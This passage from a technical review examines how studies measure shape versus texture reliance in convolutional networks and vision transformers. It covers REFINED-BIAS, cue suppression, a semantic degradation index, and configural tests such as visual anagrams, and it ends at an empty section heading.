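The restricted list also has advantages. The people in the laboratory had only 16 options, so restricting the networks makes the comparison more equal. It also leaves more answers to count. With all 1,000 labels, on the averages above, a CNN names either class on only 25% of the images, or about 300 of the 1,200, and 48 of those are shape answers. If the images are treated as independent, a score of 16% from 300 answers has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so small differences in shape bias between a CNN and a ViT may be due to chance.

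### A test with separate images

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the conflict test with REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture in separate images. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs for each category, 6,000 in total.

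Shape images are made by cutting out the object, blurring its interior to remove the surface pattern, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. Texture images are made by cutting patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranging them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, and they agreed with each other (0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture) much more than they did on the cue-conflict images.

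The score uses the network's full ranking of the 1,000 classes. If the correct class for image $i$ has rank $r_i$, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of images. This measure, called the mean reciprocal rank, gives partial credit for near misses. If the correct class comes first, second and tenth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Each network gets one score for shape and another for texture, so a gain in one doesn't automatically lower the other. Kim and colleagues also compute a preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

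The separate scores give a different picture of the architectures. All the networks in this table learned only from ImageNet:

| Model | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Inception V3 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ViT-B | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| ViT-S | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Swin-S | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.75 |
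| CMT-S | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| CMT-B | 0.89 | 0.62 |

Swin and CMT are more sensitive to shape than the plain ViTs, yet Swin had the lowest shape bias of the three designs on the cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues think Swin and CMT are more sensitive to shape because they build global information from local features. Swin's low shape bias would then come from its high sensitivity to texture, which outweighs its sensitivity to shape when the two cues conflict.

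Among the CNNs, those with wider receptive fields are more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in magnitude. A single ratio can't distinguish these two changes.

The transformers also score higher than ResNet-50 on both cues, but this comparison is unfair too because the training recipes differ. The eight ResNet-50s trained with mixed images scored 0.74 to 0.85 for shape and 0.60 to 0.74 for texture. Their shape scores match or exceed those of the plain ViTs, so this test provides little evidence that attention by itself makes a network better at recognising shape.

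Kim and colleagues also tested two groups of ViTs with much larger training sets. OpenCLIP models use the CLIP method, and DINOv2 models learn from images without labels. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a linear classifier on top. REFINED-BIAS showed a significant preference for shape in all six models. The cue-conflict test showed the same preference in all three DINOv2 models, but in only one of the three OpenCLIP models.

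### Does the replacement do better?

To check REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues used 32 ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. One was a baseline trained with random crops, and each of the others added another method. They first stated how each group of methods should affect the preference for shape, then compared results from the two tests with these expectations.

| Added training | Networks | Expected shift | Cue-conflict test | REFINED-BIAS |
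|---|---|---|---|---|
| images that favour shape over texture | 3 | to shape | none (p = 0.18) | to shape (p = 0.018) |
| contrastive learning | 3 | to shape | none (p = 0.68) | to shape (p = 0.009) |
| texture distortion | 5 | to shape | to shape (p = 0.003) | to shape (p = 0.010) |
| mixed images | 8 | to shape | to texture (p < 0.001) | to shape (p = 0.002) |
| adversarial training | 12 | none | to shape (p < 0.001) | none (p = 0.49) |

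Contrastive learning trains a network to represent altered copies of the same photograph similarly. Adversarial training trains it on images with tiny changes that would otherwise mislead it. "None" in the table means no statistically significant shift.

REFINED-BIAS matches the expectations in every row, but the older test's failures are less clear. In the first row, all three networks had a higher shape bias than the baseline (23%, 31% and 37%, against 22%). The increase isn't statistically significant, largely because a significance test on three networks can detect only very consistent effects.

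In one series of networks with increasingly strong adversarial training, shape bias over all labels rose steadily from 24% to 90%. But the most strongly trained network was less sensitive than the baseline to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57). Kim and colleagues conclude that the high shape-bias ratio is misleading, because changes too small to see shouldn't affect a preference for shape.

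The researchers are right that this network isn't better at recognising shapes. But such training could plausibly make fine texture less useful to a network, and a shift that grows so regularly with the strength of the training is unlikely to be an accident. The cue-conflict test may have detected a real change in which cue determines the network's answer. If so, the new test's agreement with the researchers' expectation counts against it here. The researchers also judge the methods of Tartaglini and colleagues and of Burgert and colleagues by whether the results match their expectations. Both methods fail, but those failures are only as informative as the expectations.

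The choice of categories also affects the outcome. When Kim and colleagues repeated the check with categories that have less distinctive shapes or textures, none of the four expected shifts towards shape was significant, but adversarial training did have a significant effect. They take this as a reason to use distinctive categories, but it also means the results may not hold for the many ImageNet classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture.

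The test never compares two cues for the same object, because the shape images and the texture images come from different categories. A network might recognise a drawing of an hourglass and still identify cats by their fur. The level of the preference score is also hard to interpret. A score of 0.5 means only that a network did equally well on these drawings and these patches, not that it has no preference between shape and texture. Harder drawings would lower the score.

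White contours on a black background are also very different from anything in ImageNet, the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. The CNNs did fairly well, ranking the correct class first for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. Still, networks trained on heavily altered images may do better simply because they can handle unusual pictures, which could explain part of the gain from mixed-image recipes.

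Most importantly, REFINED-BIAS never puts the cues in conflict. Kim and colleagues argue that the test still measures preference, because it shows which information a model can use in its pure form. But a network that recognises both cues equally well on their own could still choose texture whenever the two disagree. The sensitivity scores can therefore supplement the cue-conflict test but not replace it.

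Neither test measures how much a network depends on each cue to classify an ordinary photograph, where shape and texture indicate the same class. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, call this reliance and distinguish it from preference. Burgert and colleagues draw the same distinction and argue that when cues conflict, a network may follow one only because it is more prominent in the picture. They used cue suppression to measure reliance.

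## What happens to accuracy when one cue is removed?

In a cue-suppression test, a network that loses a lot of accuracy without texture must have needed texture. A small loss is harder to interpret, because a network might use an animal's fur when it is available and the outline of the ear when it isn't. Retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals, therefore measures how well a network performs without a cue.

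In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues tested people and twelve networks on images with one cue suppressed, and concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues altered the images differently in 2026 and concluded that CNNs rely more on texture. In both experiments, however, most transformers lost less accuracy than most CNNs, whichever of the two cues the researchers suppressed.

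### Shuffling, filtering and removing colour

Burgert and colleagues suppressed local shape by cutting each 224×224 image into a 6×6 grid and shuffling the squares. Each square is about 37 pixels wide, so it keeps textures such as fur, but contours break off at its borders. They shuffled a 3×3 grid to suppress global shape and converted the image to grey to remove colour.

For texture they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In the standard form, the weight of neighbour $q$ in the average for pixel $p$ is

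$$w(p,q)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}-\frac{(I_p-I_q)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

where $\|p-q\|$ is the distance between the two pixels and $I_p - I_q$ their difference in colour value. The window was only 12 pixels wide and $\sigma_s$ was 75, so distance hardly matters. Colour makes the difference: with $\sigma_c = 170$, a neighbour of the same colour has a weight of about 1, and one that differs by 170 levels has a weight of about 0.61. The average draws more on pixels from the same side of a strong contour, so the filter smooths fur more than it smooths the outline of the animal.

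The researchers checked these alterations on 800 ImageNet images. Their texture score averages two measures, the variance of brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in rapid brightness changes. Their shape score averages two measures of how well edges match those of the original. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score. The 6×6 shuffle left 100% of the texture score and 18% of the shape score. Both alterations therefore reduce the cue they target without removing it completely, and the shuffle reduces shape much more than the filter reduces texture.

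### People and twelve networks

The test set had 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people each saw every photograph once, in one of five versions (the original, the two shuffles, the filtered image or the grey one), so nobody could recognise a shuffled picture from having seen the original. The timing and the noise pattern were the same as in the cue-conflict experiment.

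The networks classified the same images. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the ImageNet classes in the right category a combined probability above 0.5. The table shows retained accuracy for people and eight of the networks. ResNet50-standard was trained with only random crops and mirror images, while ResNet50-sota was trained with a long modern training recipe.

| Observer | Weights (millions) | Data beyond standard ImageNet | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
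|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50-standard | 26 | none | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50-sota | 26 | none | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 29 | full ImageNet | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 30 | JFT | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 87 | full ImageNet | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 87 | none | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin | 88 | none | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
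| CLIP ViT | 87 | 400 million captioned images | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The 6×6 shuffle reduced accuracy the most for all those tested. ResNet50-standard lost 72% of its accuracy under the shuffle and only about 20% under the texture filter, which is the main evidence for the claim that CNNs rely on local shape. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, a pretrained ResNet-50 also did best with only shape left, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour.

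Suppressing shape hurt the transformers in the table less than the CNNs, the opposite of what we would expect if transformers relied more on shape, as is popularly believed. Burgert and colleagues note that the ViT closely resembles ResNet50-sota, and they take this as evidence against the view that transformers are inherently more shape-oriented. DeiT and Swin did retain about ten percentage points more than ResNet50-sota after the shuffle, with no extra training images. But they have more than three times as many weights, so attention is only one possible cause.

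One could instead compare the two losses within each network, since every network received the same alterations. ResNet50-sota lost 2.9 times as much accuracy from shuffling as from filtering. The ratio was 3.1 for Swin, 3.6 for DeiT, 4.6 for the ViT and 4.7 for ConvNeXtV2. The families overlap on this measure too, with the three transformers falling between the two CNNs, although the ratios are rough because the losses from filtering were so small.

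The selection of photographs could have affected these numbers. The researchers mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and added others by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens. ResNet50-standard had the highest accuracy of all the networks on the unaltered images, 95.4%. Selecting for confidence probably didn't cause its sharp drop in accuracy under shuffling, since a network that starts out very confident can lose more confidence before it misclassifies an image. But the selection may have favored photographs whose cues suit a ResNet.

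Texture has a larger effect across all 1,000 ImageNet classes than in a smaller set of them, but local shape still matters more than texture. On average, a ResNet-50 retained 62% of its accuracy after filtering suppressed texture and 24% after shuffling disrupted local shape. Shuffling reduced its accuracy more than filtering did in 88% of the classes. The model depended unusually little on local shape in classes such as corn, zebra and stone wall.

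The 0.5 threshold also puts networks at a disadvantage in the comparison with people. Suppose a network gives "dog" 45% and spreads the rest thinly over the other categories. "Dog" is its best guess, but the scoring counts it as a failure, whereas a person who is barely sure can still click on "dog". Burgert and colleagues rescored three CNNs by their best guess alone. After the shuffle, ResNet50-standard rose from 27.6% to 36.1% and ConvNeXtV2 from 64.7% to 74.8%, which is almost the human figure. They did not report the same check for a transformer. CLIP's close match with people on local shape may therefore be weaker evidence about the effect of training on captions than it seems.

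Shuffling also leaves a grid of false edges. As a control, the researchers pasted only the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the intact original. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone reduced ResNet50-standard to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. So the broken contours matter, but much of the damage comes from lines unrelated to the object. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines and 35% with full shuffling. Networks differ in how well they tolerate such lines, and training that pastes rectangles into images could plausibly help. Without the same control on a ViT, nobody can tell how much of the transformers' advantage under shuffling comes from tolerating the lines better.

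The significance tests compare people with ResNet50-standard, not CNNs with transformers, so they don't establish whether the two families differ either. They use four pairs of values, and the differences between people and the model are large and consistent.

### How much does each alteration destroy?

Jiang and colleagues object that the shuffle and the filter remove unequal amounts of the information that identifies a category. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling than from filtering because it relies on shape, or because shuffling removes more of that information. The low-level scores can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, the shape score drops sharply when an image of a cat is shifted five pixels sideways, even though the cat is still easy to recognize.

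People lost 24% of their accuracy from shuffling and 2% from filtering, so shuffling was much harsher for them too. ResNet50-standard lost three times as much as people from shuffling and about ten times as much from filtering. Judged by these ratios, it is unusually sensitive to losing texture. But its gap with people in percentage points is larger for local shape, at 49 compared with 18 for texture. I see no neutral reason to prefer either calculation, and the factor of ten depends on a human loss close to zero.

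Jiang and colleagues' remedy is a common scale for damage, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). They compute it without using any of the networks under test:

1. Shrink each image to 128×128 pixels and divide it into 21 overlapping regions: the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths. In every region, describe the brightness changes at several scales with wavelets, a standard set of small wave-shaped patterns, and join the results into one long list of numbers.
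2. Using the unaltered images only, find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories. This takes two steps. Principal component analysis first reduces the list to at most 512 numbers, and linear discriminant analysis then reduces those to at most 15.
3. Apply exactly the same calculation to the altered images, so that each becomes a point $z_i$ in the same space.
4. Measure how far apart the categories lie compared with the spread inside them:

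$$J=\frac{\sum_k n_k\|\mu_k-\mu\|^2}{\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\|z_i-\mu_k\|^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in category $k$, $\mu_k$ is the category's mean point, $\mu$ is the mean of all the points, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The index compares the value for the altered images with the value for the clean ones:

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{cond}}{J_{clean}}$$

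If an alteration lowers $J$ from 3 to 1.2, its SDI is 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as separable as before the alteration.

The researchers also tested different alterations, suppressing texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes the image smoothly and so leaves no false edges. They applied both at many strengths and plotted retained accuracy against SDI. Where the two SDI ranges overlapped, all five CNNs retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these alterations.

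Changing the alterations could have caused this reversal even without the matching. In a pilot that used one fixed, unmatched strength of each alteration, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur. Blur also suppresses texture less selectively than the bilateral filter. The correlation of brightness gradients with the original, one of the edge measures, was about 0.57 after blur and 0.86 after the filter. Softened contours may therefore account for some of the accuracy that CNNs lose under blur.

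The handcrafted features could also bias the comparison towards texture. They record wavelet values at each position, so moving a contour changes them even when the object remains easy to recognise. A fairly harmless distortion could then receive a high SDI and be matched with a more damaging blur. Shrinking the images to 128×128 has a similar effect, because it discards fine detail before the SDI is computed. Blur that removes this detail from the full-size image deprives the network of information but barely raises the SDI. It is unclear how large these effects are, and measuring the SDI of an image shifted by five pixels would be a good first check.

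Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of category separation, so the exact formula for $J$ is a less likely source of error. A stronger check would replace the wavelets with a different reference, such as human accuracy on the same blurred and distorted images.

### The two families under blur and distortion

The choice of features matters much less for the comparison between CNNs and transformers, because all the networks receive the same altered images and each set has a single SDI. A different index would move the points along the horizontal axis but couldn't change which network retained more accuracy on a given set.

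The pilot gives exact figures for five networks of each kind, at one fixed strength of blur and one of distortion:

| Network | Type | Retained under blur | Retained under distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CNN | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | CNN | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| InceptionV3 | CNN | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | CNN | 71.0% | 72.1% |
| EfficientNet | CNN | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| **CNN mean** | | **68.3%** | **72.3%** |
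| ViT-Imagenet | transformer | 73.1% | 78.4% |
| Swin-B | transformer | 79.5% | 84.2% |
| ViT-CLIP | transformer | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| BEiTv2 | transformer | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| DeiT3 | transformer | 93.5% | 85.3% |
| **Transformer mean** | | **83.6%** | **84.2%** |

The transformers led the CNNs by 15 percentage points under blur and by 12 under distortion. They stayed ahead at most levels of blur. Under distortion, the two families performed similarly at low SDI, and the CNNs fell behind only when the distortion was severe.

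The gap between the family means remains without the two transformers that were pretrained differently, ViT-CLIP, which learned from captioned images, and BEiTv2, which first learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures. Excluding them leaves the transformer means at 82.0% and 82.6%. The training recipes of the other models may also differ. DeiT3 is essentially a plain ViT with a newer recipe, yet under blur it retained 20 points more than ViT-Imagenet, a larger difference than the one between the family means. ViT-Imagenet even did slightly worse under blur than EfficientNet.

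Swin and ConvNeXt are a better pair to compare because they are the closest match in design. Under blur, Swin retained 15 points more accuracy than ConvNeXt. With Burgert and colleagues' bilateral filter, however, Swin retained 90.6% and ConvNeXt 91.0%. One possible explanation is that blur softens contours, while the filter largely preserves them. If so, Swin's lead under blur may have little to do with texture. The networks may also have differed in size or training between the two experiments.

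Jiang and colleagues then asked whether the transformers' advantage extends beyond classification. Using brain scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs, they fitted a linear model to predict activity in visual cortex from a network's internal values. The predictions became worse when the networks were given blurred or distorted versions of the photographs, but less so for transformers. Because the brain responses were always to the original photographs, this result shows that transformers' internal values change less in the respects that matter for these predictions, not that transformers respond to a blurred picture as people do.

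### Attention as a low-pass filter

Park and Kim proposed in 2022 that attention acts as a low-pass filter, which could explain why blur reduces accuracy less in transformers than in convolutional networks. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes across an image, such as the difference between a dark animal and a bright sky, and weakens rapid ones, such as the alternation of light and dark hairs.

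This could happen because each output of attention is an average with positive weights. If four tokens have the values 0, 2, 0, 2 and attention weights them equally, every output is 1, so the alternation is lost and only the mean remains. A convolutional filter can have negative weights, which let it remove the mean and keep rapid changes. With weights of −1, 2, −1, it turns a flat stretch of 1, 1, 1 into 0, and a peak of 0, 2, 0 into 4. A network that averages away rapid changes would rely on them less, so its accuracy would fall less when blur removes them.

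But attention averages tokens, each of which already contains the fine texture of its patch, so this differs from blurring pixels. Attention can also put nearly all its weight on one token, which leaves almost no averaging. ConvNeXtV2 has no attention, yet it withstood the bilateral filter as well as the ViT did. The frequency account may describe what attention layers tend to do, but it isn't needed to explain a network's resistance to texture suppression.

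### Reading the edges that remain

If transformers make better use of shape than CNNs do, they should perform better on images that have lost their texture but kept some of their edges. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested this prediction on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes.

The images came from an unusual kind of attack. Instead of misleading a network with a tiny change, Borji's method makes a large change and keeps the answer correct. Given an image $x$ with label $y$ and a network $f$, it searches for an altered image $x'$ such that

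$$D(x,x')>\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=y$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two images and $\epsilon$ sets the minimum size of the change. In images made with ResNet-18, a small CNN, the similarity of texture to the original fell to zero by $\epsilon = 5$, while the edge-preservation score was still 0.45.

Borji then gave images made with CNNs to a second CNN and to a small ViT trained from scratch. The ViT retained 8 to 11 percentage points less accuracy than the second CNN at every $\epsilon$ of 2.5 or more. The prediction was wrong, and Borji concludes that a bias towards shape doesn't help a network recognise these images.

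That conclusion holds only if the surviving edges are useful for classification, and they may not be. A classifier trained on edge drawings alone got 60% of the original images right but only 19% at $\epsilon = 5$, where guessing would give 10%. VGG-11, the second CNN, still scored 80% on the same images, and it can hardly have reached that score by using the remaining outlines.

The alteration itself is a likelier source. The method adds whatever patterns keep ResNet-18 confident, and another CNN may respond to some of the same patterns. When Borji replaced them with random noise of equal size, VGG-11's accuracy fell to 20%. The ViT's disadvantage may therefore reflect similarities between the two CNNs. The ViT was also less accurate on the original images, at 83% against 90% for VGG-11, and Borji assumed from earlier work that it would favour shape.

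### Grating squares and dotted circles

When a network trained on photographs relies on texture, the cause could be its design or how informative texture is in those images. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, tried to isolate the effect of design with an artificial task that a network could solve from either shape or texture alone. In the training set, every square has a grating and every circle has dots. The images are 28×28 pixels, and the objects vary in size and position.

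Kayyam trained four kinds of network on 5,000 such images, without augmentation, and averaged ten runs for each condition. The networks were a CNN, a ViT, a sparse CNN and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The sparse CNN limits how many units can be active. The MLP is an older design that feeds every pixel into every unit of its first layer and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The test images either matched the training set, had their textures swapped, showed texture without a shape, or showed a shape with neutral texture.

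All the networks were almost perfectly accurate when shape and texture agreed. When the textures were swapped, accuracy measured by shape fell sharply because the predictions followed texture. The networks were also consistently more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. The sparse CNN used shape more than the others did, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

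*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, the paper behind this case study, concludes that texture bias is rooted in architecture rather than in data or optimisation alone. The comparison doesn't support attributing the bias to convolution. An MLP has no small filters or pooling, and Kayyam reasons that any reliance on texture in an MLP must come from the data. If the MLP also relies on texture, as the general description of the results implies, convolution isn't necessary for the effect. The ViT's preference for texture would likewise count against the popular contrast between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

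A simpler explanation is that texture was the easier cue in this task. A few pixels anywhere inside the object are enough to tell a grating from dots, but a small square and a small circle on a 28×28 grid differ mainly at the corners. The texture-only images also favour texture, because the pattern fills the whole frame instead of just the object. Kayyam accepts that networks prefer features that are easy to extract, but argues that architecture helps determine which features are easy. One could test this by making the textures harder to distinguish and the shapes easier, and seeing whether the CNN switches to shape later than the MLP and the ViT do.

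## Do the models use the shape of the whole object or only its parts?

Configural processing means recognising an object by how its parts are arranged. A network that detects only the parts, and not their arrangement, can't tell a cat from a jumble of ears, paws and tail.

A network can have a high shape bias without configural processing. A picture of a cat covered in elephant skin still contains the outline of each ear. A network with a detector for pointed ears, perhaps thirty pixels wide, could classify the picture as a cat regardless of where the ears are, and the cue-conflict test would count that as a shape answer. With enough detectors of this kind, a network could reach a shape bias of 100% without using the global shape. To test whether a network uses global shape, an experimenter has to keep the parts and change their arrangement.

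### Early evidence from CNNs

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested two CNNs, AlexNet and VGG-19. They first filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the rest. It gave the shape class a higher probability than the texture class for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. One explanation that Baker and colleagues consider is that manufactured objects often have distinctive local contours, while animals of different species have similar ones.

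The networks did even worse on 20 photographs of glass figurines and 40 outline drawings, where neither network's first choice was ever correct. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the drawings, probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin dark lines on white. The unfamiliar style alone could explain the failures, as with the silhouettes and line drawings that Geirhos and colleagues used.

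The last experiment is more informative because it started from silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, as a later article by the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, explains. When Baker and colleagues scrambled the parts of each silhouette but preserved many of its local edges, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks' labels stayed the same. When they kept the global shape but altered the local contours, people had no difficulty, but the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that CNNs have access to local shape but not global shape.

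The scrambling result supports this conclusion better than the contour result does. A network that relied on the whole outline should have changed its answers when scrambling broke up the outline. Altering the contours also adds edges that the network may misidentify, so even a network that uses global shape could fail that test. Both networks are also old, and the study predates the first ViTs.

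Silhouettes may also make networks look worse at shape than they are. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, rendered 120,000 images of 3D models whose textures they had replaced, some with shading and shadows and some without. People recognised the shapes much better than any network did, but the gap was smaller when the images included shading. Shading helped people mainly with unusual viewpoints and helped the networks most with typical ones. The researchers suggest that people use shading to work out an object's 3D form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern.

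### Classifying without any arrangement

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how accurate a classifier can be if it entirely ignores how the parts of an image are arranged. Their BagNet, the ResNet-50 variant with very small receptive fields, adds up the evidence for each class from every small square of the image, regardless of where the squares are.

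BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images when it used squares of 33×33 pixels, each about 2% of the image. With squares of 17×17 pixels, it matched AlexNet. Doshi and colleagues report that its first choice was correct for 61% of images with 33-pixel squares, 55% with 17-pixel squares and 41% with 9-pixel squares.

Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks overtook older bag-of-features classifiers mostly through better fine-tuning, not because they use a different strategy. BagNet shows that local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, so training on ImageNet puts little pressure on a network to learn global shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 may still use the arrangement of parts. Its first choice is correct about 15 percentage points more often than the best BagNet's, and the extra accuracy could come from arrangement or from local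 patterns wider than 33 pixels.

### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues made visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures that use the same 16 square pieces in different arrangements. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

A diffusion model generated the pairs. This type of image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step to fit a text description. At each step, the model estimates which noise to remove to make the canvas look like a painting of a wolf. The method then rearranges the canvas, and the model makes a second estimate for a painting of an elephant. The method moves the second estimate back to the original layout, combines it with the first and removes the combined noise from the canvas. After many steps, the canvas shows a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the prompts asked for simple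 black paint on a grey background, so that surface and colour would reveal little about the subject.

The test has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs it solves:

$$\text{CSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

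Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their categories, and $f$ is the network. The term in the sum is 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A network that ignores arrangement must give both pictures the same answer, so it scores zero. Random guessing scores 1/81 on average, or about one of the 72 pairs. Unlike shape bias, the score doesn't rise when a network merely gets worse at recognising texture.

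Moving the pieces creates new local patterns where they meet, and a network might recognise the animals from these joins. The networks also receive only the central 224×224 pixels of each 256×256 picture, so different pieces lose their margins in the two arrangements. Doshi and colleagues checked for such local cues with BagNets, whose receptive fields cover the joins but can't relate distant pieces. The BagNets solved between one and four pairs, so patterns up to 33 pixels wide are of little help, though somewhat wider ones might help.

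### Which networks solve the anagrams?

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. The table shows those for which they give exact scores:

| Network | Type | Main source of training | CSS | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | CNN | ImageNet labels | 1% | 1 |
| BagNet-9 | CNN | ImageNet labels | 3% | 2 |
| BagNet-33 | CNN | ImageNet labels | 6% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | ImageNet labels | 17% | 12 |
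| ViT-B/16 | ViT | labelled images | 24% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | ViT | images without labels | 61% | 44 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | ViT | captioned images | 78% | 56 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | ViT | captioned images | 78% | 56 |

The highest scores all came from ViTs trained without labels or with captions, and the best of them came close to people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. But attention alone doesn't lead a network to use global shape. The ViT trained on labels solved only five more pairs than ResNet-50. Even if it solved all of ResNet-50's pairs and five others, a sign test would give p = 0.06, so this comparison doesn't establish a difference. The SigLIP model has the same basic design as the ViT trained on labels and slightly lower ImageNet accuracy (75.0% against 76.4%), yet it solved more than three times as many pairs.

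The ranking can't show whether attention is necessary, because the DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models were all ViTs. A CNN trained on the same captions might do as well. Some of SigLIP's lead may also come from familiarity with paintings, which are common in large collections of captioned web images and rare in ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary paintings in the same style would show how much.

ResNet-50's score is low, but twelve pairs is far more than chance and three times the best BagNet's score, so this CNN probably makes some use of the arrangement of parts. Baker and colleagues' claim that CNNs have no access to global shape looks too strong for ResNet-50.

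The anagrams also confirm that shape bias can increase with little change in configural processing. Doshi and colleagues compared ordinary CNNs with versions trained on stylised images, versions trained to resist adversarial changes, and versions in which only the most active units pass on their values. All three methods raised shape bias substantially, but CSS hardly changed. Across all 86 networks, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

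CSS also correlated more strongly than shape bias did with four other measures, including resistance to noise (0.81 against 0.62) and reliance on the object instead of the background (0.76 against 0.32). Large modern networks tend to do better on many tests at once, so these correlations don't show that configural processing makes networks robust.

### Blocking attention

Doshi and colleagues blocked some of the attention between patches in DINOv2-B/14, a ViT that divides the image into a 16×16 grid of patches, and observed the effect. Each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps in one condition, and only to patches farther away in the other. They applied these limits at different depths of the network and never restricted the class token.

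Blocking attention between distant patches in the middle layers sharply reduced the configural shape score (CSS) and greatly changed the class token, but doing so in early or late layers had much less effect. Blocking attention between nearby patches had almost no effect in any layer. Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range attention is both necessary and sufficient for the network's performance on anagrams.

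However, the two conditions block very different numbers of patches. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. Limiting attention to these nearby patches blocks about 95% of all patches, while the opposite condition blocks about 5%. A drop in CSS could therefore reflect the number of patches blocked rather than their distance. Letting each patch attend to 13 patches scattered across the image would separate the two explanations.

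A comparison with the label-trained ViT-B/16 partly answers this objection. Restricting attention to nearby patches blocks a similar share of that model's attention but changes its class token less. DINOv2 therefore seems to depend more on wide attention than the low-scoring ViT does, even if distance isn't the only reason DINOv2's class token changed.

CNNs have no attention to block, so to include them, Doshi and colleagues measured how similarly a network represents two pictures at each layer. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures with the same pieces had more similar representations. Starting shortly after the middle of the network, representations of the same animal became more similar, and by the end, sharing pieces no longer affected the similarity. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces still had more similar representations through the last layer.

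In a later conference paper, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated information about position from information about content in each layer. In networks with high scores, the layout of positions stays intact into deep layers while distant patches modify each patch's content. Blocking the influence of distant patches in the middle layers again made CSS collapse. The summary reports that label-trained ViTs and CNNs both fail the test, even when they match the higher-scoring models in ImageNet accuracy.

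### Shuffled patches

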